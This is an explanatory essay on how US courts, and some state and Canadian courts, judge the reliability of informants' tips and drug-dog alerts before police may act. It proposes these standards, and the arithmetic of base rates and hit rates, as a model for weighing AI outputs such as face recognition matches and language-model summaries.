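# Legal reliability standards for informants and sniffer dogs as templates for trusting AI outputs

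## What does the law require before officials act on someone else's word?

In the United States, a police officer needs evidence to stop, search or arrest someone, and a judge may later ask how good that evidence was. Much of it comes second-hand. An informant tells a detective that a neighbour keeps heroin in the kitchen, a stranger calls about a man with a gun, or a drug-sniffing dog sits down beside a parked car. The officer has to decide what to do, and usually can't check how the source arrived at its report. The informant may be lying, and the dog can't explain what it smelled. Courts have spent decades working out when officers may act on such sources anyway. Officers are now in much the same position when a face recognition program returns a name and they have little idea how the program arrived at it.

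The courts' tests come from the law of the Fourth Amendment, the part of the US Constitution that forbids "unreasonable searches and seizures". Both terms are broad enough that stopping a person from walking away is a seizure and patting down the outside of their coat is a search. The amendment also requires a warrant to be supported by probable cause and a sworn statement. It does not specify how much evidence makes probable cause, or what an officer needs for something milder than an arrest, so the Supreme Court has set two levels of evidence.

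### Probable cause

An officer needs the higher level, probable cause, for an arrest or a full search. The usual starting point is the Supreme Court's *Brinegar v. United States* (1949). In March 1947 a federal alcohol investigator named Malsed was sitting in a parked car in Oklahoma, then a dry state, about five miles from the Missouri line. A Ford that looked heavily loaded went past, and Malsed recognised the driver, Brinegar. He had arrested Brinegar for running liquor about five months earlier and had since seen him loading liquor in Joplin, Missouri, where selling it was legal. Malsed and a colleague chased the Ford, forced it off the road and found thirteen cases of liquor.

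The trial judge thought the agents lacked probable cause until Brinegar admitted, at the roadside, that he had liquor in the car. The Supreme Court held that they had it before he spoke. The Court said probable cause exists when the facts an officer knows, from reasonably trustworthy information, would lead a person of "reasonable caution" to believe that someone has committed or is committing a crime. This standard requires more than bare suspicion but less evidence than a conviction. The Court accepted that officers applying it would sometimes make mistakes, but required that those mistakes be "those of reasonable men".

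The Supreme Court has never put a number on probable cause. It usually describes the standard as a "fair probability", a phrase it applied to an informant's tip in *Illinois v. Gates* (1983) and to a dog's alert in *Florida v. Harris* (2013). Whether a fair probability can be lower than 50% is disputed. The Congressional Research Service, in *Fourth Amendment Search Warrant Requirements* (2026), reports that the Court does not require proof that something is "more likely true than false". But *Probable Cause Pluralism* (2020), by the Harvard law professor Crespo, notes that the Court's one express rejection of a more-likely-than-not standard came in a 1983 opinion, *Texas v. Brown*, that only four justices joined and no majority has since adopted. Crespo would make "more likely than not" the default, though he concedes that most scholars read the cases the other way. He is right about where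 the phrase came from, but a firm 50% line is harder to derive from the Court's decisions, because the Court says "finely tuned standards" have no place in deciding probable cause.

Judges left to set the threshold for probable cause themselves do seem to tend towards around 50%. That was the most common answer in a survey of 166 judges that Crespo cites, though answers ranged from 10% to 90%. He also cites an experiment in which judges decided whether the same set of facts amounted to probable cause. Those who said yes put the chance of a successful search at 65% on average, and those who said no put it at 46%. So judges differ over both where the line is and how likely the same facts make a crime, which means a tip that satisfies one judge may not satisfy another.

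### Reasonable suspicion

The lower level is reasonable suspicion, which allows a brief stop, and a pat-down if the officer also has reason to think the person is armed. The Supreme Court set this standard in *Terry v. Ohio* (1968). Martin McFadden, a Cleveland detective who had patrolled the same downtown streets for 30 years, saw two men take turns walking past a shop window, looking in, and returning to confer, about a dozen times in all. He suspected they were planning an armed robbery, so he approached them and asked their names. When they mumbled a reply, he took hold of one of them, John Terry, and felt a pistol through his clothes.

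The trial judge had said that finding probable cause would stretch the facts "beyond reasonable comprehension". But the Supreme Court upheld the pat-down because McFadden could point to "specific and articulable facts" that made his fear reasonable. A hunch or an honest but unsupported belief would not have been enough. The test is what a reasonable person would have concluded from the facts, so an officer's sincere faith in a source does not by itself justify acting on it.

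McFadden saw everything himself, but an officer who acts on a message relies partly on someone else's word. Courts can disagree about how much weight to give that word, as they did in *District of Columbia v. R.W.* (2026). At about two in the morning, a radio dispatcher sent a Washington officer, Clifford Vanterpool, to check a suspicious vehicle at an address. As he pulled into the car park, two people jumped out of a car and ran. The driver, a minor identified in court papers as R.W., began to reverse with a back door still open. The local appeals court gave no weight to the radio call or the running, and found that the remaining facts were too little to justify a stop. The Supreme Court reversed without hearing argument. It held that a judge must consider all the facts together, known as the totality of the circumstances, and may not discount them one at a time.

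The Court based that ruling mostly on the two people who ran. It mentioned that the call had put Vanterpool on alert but never said who had reported the car or what was suspicious about it. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, in dissent, defended the lower court on this point, arguing that under two older decisions an officer cannot get reasonable suspicion from a colleague's unsupported hunch. The majority did not dispute this principle, which is sensible because a guess does not become more reliable when it goes out over a police radio, whether it came from a person or a program.

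### Why a bigger intrusion needs better evidence

Terry's lawyers argued that police should not be allowed to search anyone for weapons until they had enough evidence for an arrest. The Supreme Court replied in *Terry* that the two acts differ too much to share a standard. An arrest begins a prosecution and restricts a person's freedom well afterwards, whatever the outcome. A pat-down takes moments and must go no further than is needed to find a weapon. McFadden put his hand inside a pocket only after he had felt a gun. The Court still required facts to justify a pat-down, because it considered the search a "serious intrusion" that might well be humiliating.

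Crespo explains these standards in terms of who is harmed by mistakes. If officers may act on weak evidence, most of the people they search will be innocent, but if they need very strong evidence, most of the guilty will escape until more turns up. Which is worse depends on what the officer is about to do, since a mistaken stop may take a few unpleasant minutes while a mistaken arrest may lead to a night in jail or a lost job. Crespo would go further than the Court has by adding a level above ordinary probable cause for the most invasive searches. Officially, the Court treats probable cause as one fixed standard, with reasonable suspicion beneath it. Even on that view, the same report can justify a few questions at the roadside but fall far short of justifying an arrest.

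### Warrants, affidavits and suppression

A judge can check an officer's evidence after a search, or before it when the officer applies for a warrant. To get a warrant, the officer sets out the evidence in an affidavit, a sworn written statement. Under Rule 41 of the *Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure*, the judge must issue the warrant if the affidavit shows probable cause. Suppose a detective wants to search a flat because an informant claims to have bought heroin there last week. The detective swears that the informant said so. The informant normally doesn't give a sworn statement, and the resident doesn't know about the application, so the judge has only the detective's secondhand account.

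Many searches happen without a warrant. Officers may search a car on the highway without one if they have probable cause, which is why Malsed could lawfully search Brinegar's Ford, and a stop like McFadden's happens too fast to get one. In these cases a judge reviews the search afterward, when the defendant asks for suppression, a ruling that keeps unlawfully obtained evidence out of the trial. Terry asked the trial court to suppress the pistol. Had he won, the prosecution would have had to try him on a concealed-weapon charge without the pistol as evidence. A judge ruling on such a request is supposed to ignore what the search found and consider only what the officer knew beforehand.

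Courts suppress evidence to discourage unlawful searches, but the Supreme Court admitted in *Terry* that suppression does not deter officers who never intended to prosecute. Justice Robert Jackson had complained in his *Brinegar* dissent that when officers search an innocent person and find nothing, there is usually no arrest and no trial, and the courts never hear of it. Jackson was concerned with liberty, but his point also bears on how well judges can assess a source. They mostly see the cases in which the informant or the dog was right, so a source that is wrong more often than not could still look dependable to them.

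### Acting on a report and proving guilt with it

People often confuse whether an officer may act on a tip, an alert or a computer's output with whether a prosecutor may present it to a jury as proof. In *Brinegar*, Malsed testified that he had arrested Brinegar before. The court allowed this testimony at the hearing on whether the search was lawful but excluded it at the trial. Brinegar argued that evidence inadmissible at trial could not support the search either, but the Supreme Court said the two rulings were consistent.

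The rules differ because a trial and a review of a search have different purposes. A jury decides whether guilt has been proved beyond a reasonable doubt, and the rules of evidence protect the defendant from material that jurors might misuse or that the defence cannot cross-examine. A past arrest, for example, makes it more likely that a man was smuggling, but it may also persuade a jury to convict him for his reputation. A judge who reviews a search decides only whether the search was reasonable. The Court thought that officers could hardly ever act in time if they needed trial-quality evidence before every search.

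Court rulings on tips and alerts as grounds for a search address the first question. Its practical importance is easy to miss because a source that prompts a search may never come up at trial. If a face recognition match leads the police to a man's home and they find stolen goods inside, the prosecutor can build the case on the goods without mentioning the match to the jury. The search or arrest itself harms an innocent man, and a strict rule about trial evidence does nothing to prevent that.

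### Three rates

A court may decline to put a number on probable cause, but when a source repeatedly gives the same kind of signal, its right and wrong signals can be counted. Three figures matter, and confusing them is the most common mistake in arguments about reliability. The base rate is how common the thing sought is before the source gives any signal. The false-positive rate is the share of innocent cases in which the source signals. The hit rate is the share of signals that are correct.

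Imagine that a drug dog sniffs 1,000 cars, of which 50 have drugs inside. The numbers are invented.

| | Dog alerts | Dog does not alert | All cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs in the car | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| No drugs in the car | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

The base rate is 50 cars in 1,000, or 5%. The dog alerts to 95 of the 950 clean cars, a false-positive rate of 10%. It is right in 45 of its 140 alerts, a hit rate of about 32%.

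A handler could truthfully testify that this dog finds 90% of the drugs and wrongly alerts to only one clean car in ten. Although a listener would probably conclude that an alert is right about nine times in ten, about two alerts in three are wrong because clean cars far outnumber cars with drugs. (Bayes' theorem is the general rule behind this arithmetic.) The hit rate, meaning the share of alerts that are right, is the figure closest to what a judge has to decide, which is how likely this search was to find something. With a hit rate of 32%, a judge who puts probable cause at 10% would allow the search, while a judge who puts it at 50% would want more evidence, such as a driver who changes his story.

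### The AI outputs in question

Four kinds of AI output raise the same problem as tips and alerts. A match links a record to a person or thing. For example, face recognition software might compare a still from a shop camera with a database of driving-licence photographs and return a likely name. An alarm reports that something is happening, such as a gunshot picked up by street microphones. Someone could check whether each match or alarm was right and keep a tally, much as they could with a sniffer dog's alerts.

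A risk score estimates how likely a person is to do something, such as miss a court date, or how likely a parcel is to contain contraband. It has no false-positive rate until someone chooses the score at which officers will act. Raising that threshold generally means officers bother fewer innocent people but miss more guilty ones. The choice of threshold is easy to overlook because it can be hidden in a settings menu.

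The last kind is a written statement by a language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce text. A police department might use one to draft an officer's report from body camera audio, or to summarise a year of someone's messages. One such summary may contain thirty claims, some copied correctly, some garbled and perhaps one with no basis in the messages. A judge who knew only the error rate for the whole document would know very little about whether the one sentence the search depends on is accurate.

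## When may police act on an informant's tip?

A judge who reads an informant's claim in an affidavit wants to know whether the informant tends to tell the truth (veracity) and how he learned what he reports (basis of knowledge). Both matter because an honest informant may be repeating gossip and an eyewitness may be lying. Since 1959, Supreme Court decisions have differed mostly on whether a tip needs both, or whether a strong showing of one can make up for a lack of the other.

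### A paid informant in Denver

In September 1956 Hereford, an informant whom the federal narcotics bureau paid small sums, told a Denver agent named Marsh that James Draper was selling drugs in the city. Four days later Hereford added that Draper had gone to Chicago by train and would return on the morning of the 8th or 9th with three ounces of heroin. He described Draper's build and clothes, including black shoes, and said he would be carrying a tan zipper bag and walked "real fast". Marsh watched the trains from Chicago on the 8th and saw nobody who matched the description. On the 9th a man in those clothes stepped off a train with a tan zipper bag and hurried towards the exit. Marsh arrested him without a warrant and found heroin in his coat pocket.

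The Supreme Court upheld the arrest in *Draper v. United States* (1959). Marsh, a federal narcotics agent, had always found his informant Hereford accurate, and before the arrest he had confirmed every part of the tip except that Draper was carrying heroin. The Court thought this gave him reasonable grounds to believe that part too. It never came out how Hereford knew any of this. Marsh had not tried to find out, and Hereford died four days after the arrest. Justice William Douglas, the only dissenter, wrote that if Hereford's word was enough to make this arrest lawful, it would equally have protected the police had they taken an innocent man to jail.

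The black shoes and fast walk made the tip more credible, even though neither suggests heroin, because few people could have known two days ahead what Draper would be wearing when he got off the train. Someone who did know was probably close enough to him to know why he had made the trip.

### Two requirements for every tip

In *Aguilar v. Texas* (1964), two Houston officers swore to a justice of the peace that they had "received reliable information from a credible person" that Aguilar kept heroin and other drugs at home. The justice issued a warrant, the police found heroin, and Aguilar received a 20-year sentence. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction. It held that an officer who relies on an unnamed informant must tell the judge some of the facts that led the informant to his conclusion, and some of the facts that led the officer to believe the informant. The warrant had to be justified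 by what the officers told the judge, regardless of what else they may have known.

The Court worried that accepting the Houston affidavit would create a loophole. An officer could not get a warrant by swearing only that he believed there were drugs in a house. But he could tell a colleague what he believed, and the colleague could then get the warrant by swearing that he had "reliable information from a credible person".

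For comparison, the Court printed an affidavit it had approved in 1960, which gave a judge enough detail to assess the tip. The informant in that case claimed to have bought drugs in a flat many times, most recently the day before, and listed hiding places such as under a pillow or on a window ledge. The detective added that this informant had given accurate tips before, that other sources had told him the same thing, and that both suspects had admitted using drugs.

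Justice Tom Clark, dissenting in *Aguilar*, replied that an informant should be judged by the officer's experience with him, and that two officers had sworn their informant was credible. That test addresses the informant's honesty but not how he got his information, and an honest informant may repeat a story that someone else made up.

Five years later, in *Spinelli v. United States* (1969), the Court considered a fuller affidavit. FBI agents followed William Spinelli, a suspected bookmaker, on five days in August 1965 and saw him drive into St. Louis, park near a block of flats and, once, enter a flat that had two telephones. An unnamed informant, whom the agent called reliable, said that Spinelli was taking bets on those two numbers. The Court found this insufficient. The agent gave no reason for calling the informant reliable. The informant did not claim to have seen Spinelli at work or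 placed a bet with him, so the tip could have come from "an offhand remark heard at a neighborhood bar".

The Court did accept two ways to strengthen a weak tip. An informant who doesn't explain how he knows about a crime may describe it in enough detail for a judge to rule out rumour, as Hereford had done. Police may also corroborate the tip, but it must then be as trustworthy as one that would pass without corroboration. The FBI had confirmed only that Spinelli could have used the telephones. An appeals court had upheld the warrant after considering all the information together, but the Supreme Court thought this method "paints with too broad a brush".

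Justice Byron White agreed with the result in *Spinelli* but questioned how much a confirmed detail can prove. He gave two examples, which Justice William Brennan later quoted in *Gates*. In the first, an informant reports gambling equipment in Apartment 607 and then accurately describes Apartment 201, which hardly makes him more believable about 607. In the second, he reports drugs in a safe in Apartment 300, and the building manager confirms everything except what is in the safe. White doubted that this helped much either, since the informant could have heard about the safe from anybody. The number of confirmed details is therefore a poor guide to whether a tip is reliable. A detail is worth most when it would be hard to know without also knowing about the crime.

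### The letter about Sue and Lance Gates

On 3 May 1978 the police in Bloomingdale, a Chicago suburb, received an anonymous handwritten letter about a married couple, Sue and Lance Gates. The writer said they made their living selling drugs, which they bought mostly in Florida. Sue would drive their car down, leave it to be loaded and fly home, and Lance would fly down and drive it back. The writer also said that Sue was leaving that day, that Lance would follow in a few days and return with over $100,000 worth of drugs in the boot, and that the couple had a similar amount in their basement.

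Detective Mader found the couple's address and learned that an "L. Gates" had booked a flight to West Palm Beach for 5 May. Federal agents watched Lance arrive, take a taxi to a Holiday Inn and go to a room registered to Susan Gates. At seven the next morning he left with an unidentified woman in a car with his Illinois number plate, heading north on a road that travellers to Chicago often use. Mader put all this in an affidavit, attached the letter and got a warrant for the house and the car. The police were waiting when the Gateses reached home, about 22 hours after leaving Florida. Officers found about 350 pounds of marijuana in the boot, and weapons and more marijuana in the house.

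The writer had made one mistake. Sue did not fly home from Florida but drove back with Lance.

Three Illinois courts suppressed the evidence. The state's supreme court found that the affidavit met neither of the two requirements. Nothing in it showed that the letter-writer was honest or explained how he or she knew what the letter claimed. The court thought Mader's work did not make up for this, because he had confirmed only innocent acts such as catching a flight and staying at a motel.

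In *Illinois v. Gates*, the US Supreme Court agreed that the letter alone could not justify a search, but it upheld the warrant and abandoned the two-part test. A judge should instead look at the totality of the circumstances and decide whether there is a fair probability of finding evidence in a particular place. A court reviewing the warrant should ask only whether the judge had a "substantial basis" for the decision. Veracity and basis of knowledge still matter, but strength in one can make up for weakness in the other. For example, an informant with an unusually good record of predicting a certain kind of crime need not always explain how he knows. A more doubtful informant's tip carries more weight if he describes in detail something he says he saw himself.

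The Court gave several reasons for the change. It said that tips vary too much for fixed rules, and that the people who apply such rules are often not lawyers. Police officers write affidavits in a hurry, and some magistrates have no legal training. Some courts had also applied the old test absurdly strictly. One Illinois court had rejected a proven informant's report of cocaine because the affidavit didn't explain how he could tell it from sugar or salt, even though he said he had seen cocaine many times. The Court warned that if judges were this strict, police might stop applying for warrants and look for excuses to search without them. It also thought anonymous tips were too useful to lose, and few could pass a strict two-part test because nobody can vouch for an unknown writer's honesty.

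The new test still requires more than a bare assertion. If an officer swore only that a credible person had told him about heroin in a house, the warrant would be invalid today, as it was in *Aguilar*, because the judge would merely be ratifying someone else's conclusion.

### What the dissenters answered

Justice John Paul Stevens focused on the mistake about Sue. According to the letter, one of the couple was always at home, which suggested they were guarding something there. That inference no longer held once both were in Florida. What Sue actually did also made the trip look more ordinary. It is odd to drive over a thousand miles, leave the car and fly straight back, but plenty of couples meet in Florida and drive home together. Stevens noted that the road north also goes to Disney World. The most suspicious fact in the case was the couple's nonstop drive home, but it happened after the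 judge signed the warrant and so could not help justify it.

The majority replied that informants need not be infallible, and that someone who knew the couple's unusual travel plans probably also knew about the drugs. It conceded that a talkative neighbour or a travel agent might have known the plans too. This concession weakens the case for searching the house more than the majority acknowledged, because nothing Mader confirmed concerned the basement.

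Brennan defended the old test. He argued that a short list of what to ask for helps untrained magistrates and tells police what to provide. He added that the Court had long refused warrants based only on an officer's sworn conclusions, even though it presumes officers are honest, and he saw no reason to be less strict with an anonymous letter-writer.

The choice of test did not decide how each justice voted on the warrant. White wanted to keep the two-part test and thought the warrant passed it. Stevens and Brennan thought the warrant failed even under the new test.

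| Who applied which test | Was the writer truthful? | How did the writer know? | Probable cause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois Supreme Court, two-part test | No reason to think so; police confirmed only innocent acts | Too little detail to tell | No |
| White, two-part test | Yes; the confirmed predictions show that the story was not invented | Probably inside information, given the unusual plans | Yes |
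| Majority, totality of the circumstances | Right about most things, so probably right about the drugs | Probably from the couple or someone they trusted | Yes |
| Stevens, totality of the circumstances | Unknown, and wrong on an important point | Unknown; police confirmed only ordinary travel | No |

The judges all read the same affidavit but disagreed about how much can be inferred about an informant who correctly predicts someone's travel plans. Neither test answers that question, but the choice of test can still matter in other cases. In *Gates*, the Court acknowledged that Hereford's tip about Draper might have failed a strict two-part test because Hereford never said how he knew. The tip easily passes the newer test. The Court declined to say how *Spinelli* would be decided under it.

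### What counts as a track record

The easiest way for an officer to vouch for an informant is to say that the informant has been right before. In *McCray v. Illinois* (1967), two Chicago officers, who had known their informant for one and two years respectively, testified that he had frequently given them accurate information about drugs. The detective in the model affidavit from 1960 swore only that his informant had been correct on a "previous occasion". Judges have accepted both kinds of statement, though frequent accuracy is much stronger evidence than accuracy on one occasion.

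*Adams v. Williams* (1972) shows how little an informant's record may contain. At about 2:15 one morning in Bridgeport, Connecticut, someone Sergeant John Connolly knew told him that a man in a nearby car had drugs and a gun at his waist. Connolly asked the man, Robert Williams, to open the car door, but Williams rolled down the window instead. Connolly reached in and took a loaded revolver from Williams's waistband, where the informant had said it would be. The gun had not been visible from outside the car. Connolly arrested Williams, and a search turned up heroin.

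The Court upheld Connolly's actions partly because the informant had given him information before. Justice Thurgood Marshall, dissenting, quoted Connolly's testimony about that information. The informant's only earlier report was on a different subject, homosexual activity at the local railway station, and Connolly had investigated and found nothing to substantiate it.

Even a longer record of this kind usually leaves out the failures. If an officer swears that an informant's tips have led to ten arrests, nobody can work out the hit rate without also knowing how many tips produced nothing. Subject matter is important too, since a man who has often been right about who sells drugs on his street may know nothing about guns.

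An informant with no track record may gain credibility by admitting a crime. In *United States v. Harris* (1971), several justices accepted a tip from a man who said he had been buying illegal whiskey from the suspect, reasoning that people do not lightly confess to the police. That reasoning is fair when the informant risks prosecution, but it is weaker if the police have already promised him leniency.

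### Why named citizens get more credit

Connolly had better reasons to trust his informant than the informant's record. The informant had come forward in person with a report that Connolly could check on the spot, and knowingly making a false report was a crime in Connecticut. The Court considered this a stronger case than an anonymous telephone call. It conceded that the tip might have been too weak for a search warrant or a drugs arrest, but held that it was enough for a stop. Once Connolly found the gun where the informant had said it was, he had probable cause to arrest Williams.

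Under the citizen-informant doctrine, courts give still more credit to ordinary victims and witnesses. In *Gates* the Court said that when an "unquestionably honest citizen" reports a crime, and could face prosecution for making it up, judges need not look hard at how the citizen knows. A shopkeeper who has just been robbed doesn't need a track record as an informant. She is usually describing something she witnessed, nobody has paid her, and the police know where to find her. Many drug informants, by contrast, are criminals who want money or a lighter sentence, and the Court has said that their credibility "may often be suspect".

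Accountability discourages informants from lying, because they can expect the police to come back, and may face prosecution, if the story is false. It does much less to prevent honest mistakes, since a witness who gives her name and address may still have misread a number plate in the dark. The citizen-informant doctrine is sound as a rule about veracity, but courts go too far if they treat a report as accurate just because a good citizen made it.

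The officer's honesty also matters. Judge Henry Friendly, whose court of appeals opinion Brennan quoted in his *Adams* dissent, pointed out that police could make up a vague tip after the event. Agent Marsh would hardly have been standing on the platform when Draper's train came in without a tip. But an officer who finds a gun on a man across the street can easily claim that an unnamed informant mentioned it. Friendly thought that a state relying on such a tip should have to name the informant or show that the police could not have learned the name.

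### Anonymous callers

In *Alabama v. White* (1990) the Court considered how good an anonymous tip must be to establish reasonable suspicion, a lower standard than the probable cause at issue in *Gates*. A caller told police when Vanessa White would leave a particular flat, which car she would drive and which motel she would take cocaine to. The caller said she would have about an ounce in an attaché case, according to *Alabama v. White and Its Progeny* (Smith and Jacobs, 1996), which criticises the decision. Officers saw White leave the building, get into a matching car and take the most direct route towards the motel, and they stopped her just short of it. She agreed to a search, and they found marijuana in an attaché case and, later, three milligrams of cocaine in her purse.

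The Court upheld the stop but called it a close case. It reasoned that few people know where someone is about to go, and that a caller who does know probably also has good information about any crimes. Stevens, dissenting again, thought a neighbour with a grudge could have made the same predictions by watching White's routine, since for all the officers knew she made that drive every day. The search results somewhat support his doubts about the majority's inference, because the caller was right about the journey but badly wrong about the cocaine. However, a judge reviewing the stop has to ignore those results.

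Ten years later the Court considered a case in which the caller made no predictions. The caller told Miami-Dade police that a young black man in a plaid shirt at a certain bus stop was carrying a gun. Officers found three young black men there. One, a 15-year-old whom the courts called J.L., was wearing a plaid shirt. The officers saw no gun and nothing suspicious, but they frisked him and found a gun in his pocket. Florida's lawyer told the justices that *White* was the closest case in the state's favour.

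The Court ruled unanimously for the boy in *Florida v. J.L.* (2000). The caller, whom it described as "unknown" and "unaccountable", had not explained how he knew about the gun or predicted anything the police could test. The officers had confirmed the shirt and the bus stop, but any passerby could have described those, whether or not the boy had a gun. The Court held that a tip has to be reliable about the crime, not just about which person the caller means.

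The U.S. Department of Justice had argued that an anonymous report of someone illegally carrying a concealed firearm should generally justify a stop and frisk once police have promptly confirmed the innocent details. The argument has some force, because an officer who waits for better evidence may get shot. But the Court refused to make an exception for guns, because it would have let anyone with a grudge have an enemy searched in public by making a single false call. The Court also doubted that it could limit the exception to guns, because lower courts already treated drugs and guns as going together. It left open whether a report of a bomb might be different.

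The Court was much less demanding in *Navarette v. California* (2014). An emergency caller reported that a silver Ford pickup had just run the caller's vehicle off the road, and gave the truck's number plate, location and direction. About 18 minutes after the incident, a highway patrol officer spotted the truck roughly 19 miles south. Officers followed it for about five minutes and saw nothing wrong with the driving. They stopped the truck anyway, smelled marijuana and found 30 pounds in the back.

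Five justices upheld the stop, treating the caller as anonymous. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that the caller had claimed to be an eyewitness and had reported the incident quickly, leaving little time to invent a story. He added that callers are less likely to lie to emergency lines, which record calls and help police trace them. He also reasoned that running another vehicle off the road was typical enough of drunk drivers for police to reasonably suspect that the driver was drunk.

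Justice Antonin Scalia, joined by three colleagues, dissented and called the majority's reasoning a "freedom-destroying cocktail". He had been in the majority in *White*, where the caller had at least predicted something. In *Navarette* the police had confirmed only that the truck existed and was on that road, which anyone who saw it would have known. He argued that police being able to trace the call mattered only if the caller knew they could, which nobody had shown. He also thought that five minutes of faultless driving counted against drunkenness, because a drunk driver cannot decide to drive well.

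The majority had one good reason to trust this caller more than the one in *J.L.* She said that a truck had just run her off the road, which explained how she knew about it, whereas the caller in *J.L.* never explained how he or she knew. But Scalia was right about the five minutes, because the officers had a chance to test the tip and what they saw counted against it.

### States that kept the two-part test

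*Gates* sets a minimum under the federal constitution, and state courts may require more under their state constitutions. White noted in his *Gates* opinion that Illinois was free to keep the old test. The Illinois Supreme Court adopted the new test in 1984, and most other states have also adopted it.

Massachusetts did not adopt the totality test from *Gates*. In 1980 an anonymous woman telephoned a police lieutenant there and said she had seen George Upton's motor home full of stolen goods. When the lieutenant guessed that she was Upton's former girlfriend, she admitted it and said that she wanted to "burn him". The state's highest court held that the resulting warrant lacked probable cause, but the US Supreme Court reversed that decision under *Gates*. In *Commonwealth v. Upton* (1985) the state court again held that the warrant lacked probable cause, this time under the Massachusetts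 constitution. It considered the totality test too imprecise. It said that police in the state had worked with the two-part test for years, and that definite requirements help officers and lay magistrates more than a general instruction to weigh everything.

Washington's supreme court had already kept the two-part test in *State v. Jackson* (1984), because the two requirements protect against different errors. A truthful informant can pass on bad information, and a liar can supply convincing detail. New York's highest court kept the test for warrants in *People v. Griminger* (1988), finding that it gave reasonable assurance that the source was credible and had firsthand knowledge. The supreme courts of Alaska (1985) and New Mexico (1989) thought judges could apply the two requirements sensibly without giving them up. Connecticut kept the test in 1985 but dropped it in 1991, and Tennessee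 kept it in 1989 but dropped it in 2017.

### Canada's three questions

The Supreme Court of Canada adopted a test between the two American ones in *R. v. Debot* (1989). Police had searched a man after an informer told them of a drug deal. Justice Bertha Wilson wrote that a court should ask whether the information was compelling, whether the source was credible, and whether the police had corroborated the tip before they searched. "Compelling" covers both how detailed the tip is and how the informer came to know it. Strength on one point can partly offset weakness on another, much as in *Gates*.

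Wilson also gave more guidance than the American majority on how much police must confirm. Police may need to do more checking if they cannot assess the source's credibility, or if the tip has so few details that an innocent person might fit it by coincidence. The call about J.L. would fail on every point under that approach, because the caller was unknown, gave no basis for the claim and gave a description that any passer-by could have given. The letter about the Gateses is a harder case because it was detailed, but nobody knew who wrote it or how the writer knew. A Canadian judge would have to decide whether Mader had confirmed enough before he applied for the warrant.

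## When may police act on a dog's alert?

A drug dog gives the police much less information than an informant does. Trainers teach it to signal in a recognisable way, such as by sitting down, when it smells one of a handful of drugs. Courts call this signal an alert, and it is the only information the dog gives. The threat of prosecution, which can discourage a named informant from giving false information, has no effect on a dog.

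When police search a bag or car after a dog's alert, a court may have to decide whether the sniff was itself a search, which the police would have needed to justify before bringing the dog. It may also have to decide whether the alert gave them probable cause to open the bag or car. The US Supreme Court has usually held that a sniff is not a search and that an alert does provide probable cause, so an officer who had no suspicion of drugs can lawfully search within minutes of bringing a dog.

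### Is a sniff a search?

Officers at Miami airport became suspicious of Raymond Place while he queued for a ticket, and they later found that the addresses on his luggage tags did not exist. Two federal drug agents met him in New York. When he refused to let them search his two suitcases, they drove the luggage to another airport, where a dog alerted to the smaller suitcase. By then they had held the luggage for about 90 minutes. Because it was late on a Friday, they kept it until Monday, when they got a warrant and found just over a kilogram of cocaine.

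In *United States v. Place* (1983), the Supreme Court held that a dog's sniff of luggage was not a search. A dog can sniff a closed suitcase, so the owner's other belongings stay hidden, and the sniff discloses only whether the case contains illegal drugs. The Court knew of no other police technique so limited and called the sniff "sui generis" (one of a kind). Place still won because the police had held his luggage for 90 minutes, which was too long without probable cause. Justice Brennan agreed with the result but objected that the Court did not need to rule on sniffs. Phipps (2014) points out in *Probable Cause on a Leash* that neither side had briefed or argued the question.

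The Court extended the idea to cars in *Illinois v. Caballes* (2005). A state trooper stopped Caballes for driving at 71 miles an hour on an interstate highway. A second trooper heard the radio call and walked his dog round the car while the first was still writing a warning ticket. The dog alerted at the boot, the troopers found marijuana there, and Caballes received a 12-year sentence. The stop lasted less than ten minutes.

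The Court assumed that the troopers knew nothing about Caballes except that he had been speeding, and held that they needed no suspicion of drugs to use the dog. It reasoned that nobody has a legitimate privacy interest in illegal drugs, so a technique that reveals only illegal drugs invades no privacy. It contrasted the dog with the thermal imager police had pointed at a house in an earlier case, which could also detect lawful activity, such as someone taking a bath. Caballes argued that dogs make mistakes. The Court replied that the record contained no evidence of this, and that he had not claimed a mistaken alert reveals anything private by itself.

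Justice David Souter, in dissent, wrote that the "infallible dog" is "a creature of legal fiction". He cited examples from other courts' opinions, including a postal service dog that had wrongly alerted 4 times out of 19. Another court had accepted a dog as reliable although it gave false positives between 7% and 38% of the time. Souter argued that the law should treat the sniff itself as a search, because it is the first step in a process that may end with police going through an innocent person's belongings. Otherwise, he warned, nothing in the Fourth Amendment would prevent police from walking dogs past every car in a parking garage or every pedestrian on a pavement. He did not deny that an alert could amount to probable cause.

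A FindLaw commentary on the case called this argument logically irrelevant, since a dog's mistakes do not change what a sniff is. That is true of the sniff alone, because a driver whose clean car the dog wrongly picks out has not yet lost any privacy. But Souter had the better of the argument, because if an alert is enough to justify opening the boot, only the dog's accuracy protects an innocent driver from a search.

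The Court has since set two limits on sniffs. In *Florida v. Jardines* (2013), detectives followed up an unverified tip that Jardines was growing marijuana at home. They took a dog to his front porch, where it sniffed the base of the door and sat to signal an alert. The detectives used the alert to get a warrant and found marijuana plants. Five justices held that bringing the dog to the porch was a search. The porch counts as part of the home, and visitors' implied invitation to walk up and knock does not cover investigating with a trained dog. The majority relied on Jardines's property rights and did not decide whether the sniff had also invaded his privacy.

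The other limit is that police may not extend a traffic stop for a sniff without reasonable suspicion, as the Court ruled by six votes to three in *Rodriguez v. United States* (2015). After issuing a warning ticket and returning the driver's documents, an officer asked to walk his dog round the vehicle. When the driver refused, the officer made him get out and wait for a second officer. The dog then alerted to a large bag of methamphetamine. The Court ruled as it did even though the delay was only seven or eight minutes. A sniff like the one in *Caballes* remains lawful because the dog arrived while the trooper was still writing the ticket.

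Neither limit depends on the dog's accuracy. Police may not bring a dog onto a porch uninvited, however accurate it is, and they may walk even an unreliable dog around any car whose driver is waiting for a ticket. A court that examines the dog's accuracy at all must therefore do so when it decides how much weight to give the alert.

### Aldo and the two stops

The leading case on when police may act on a dog's alert is *Florida v. Harris* (2013). On 24 June 2006, William Wheetley, a sheriff's officer in Liberty County, Florida, pulled over Clayton Harris's truck for an expired number plate. Harris was shaking and breathing fast, and he had an open can of beer in the cup holder. When he refused to let Wheetley search the truck, Wheetley fetched Aldo, a German shepherd trained to detect methamphetamine, marijuana, cocaine, heroin and ecstasy. Aldo alerted at the handle of the driver's door.

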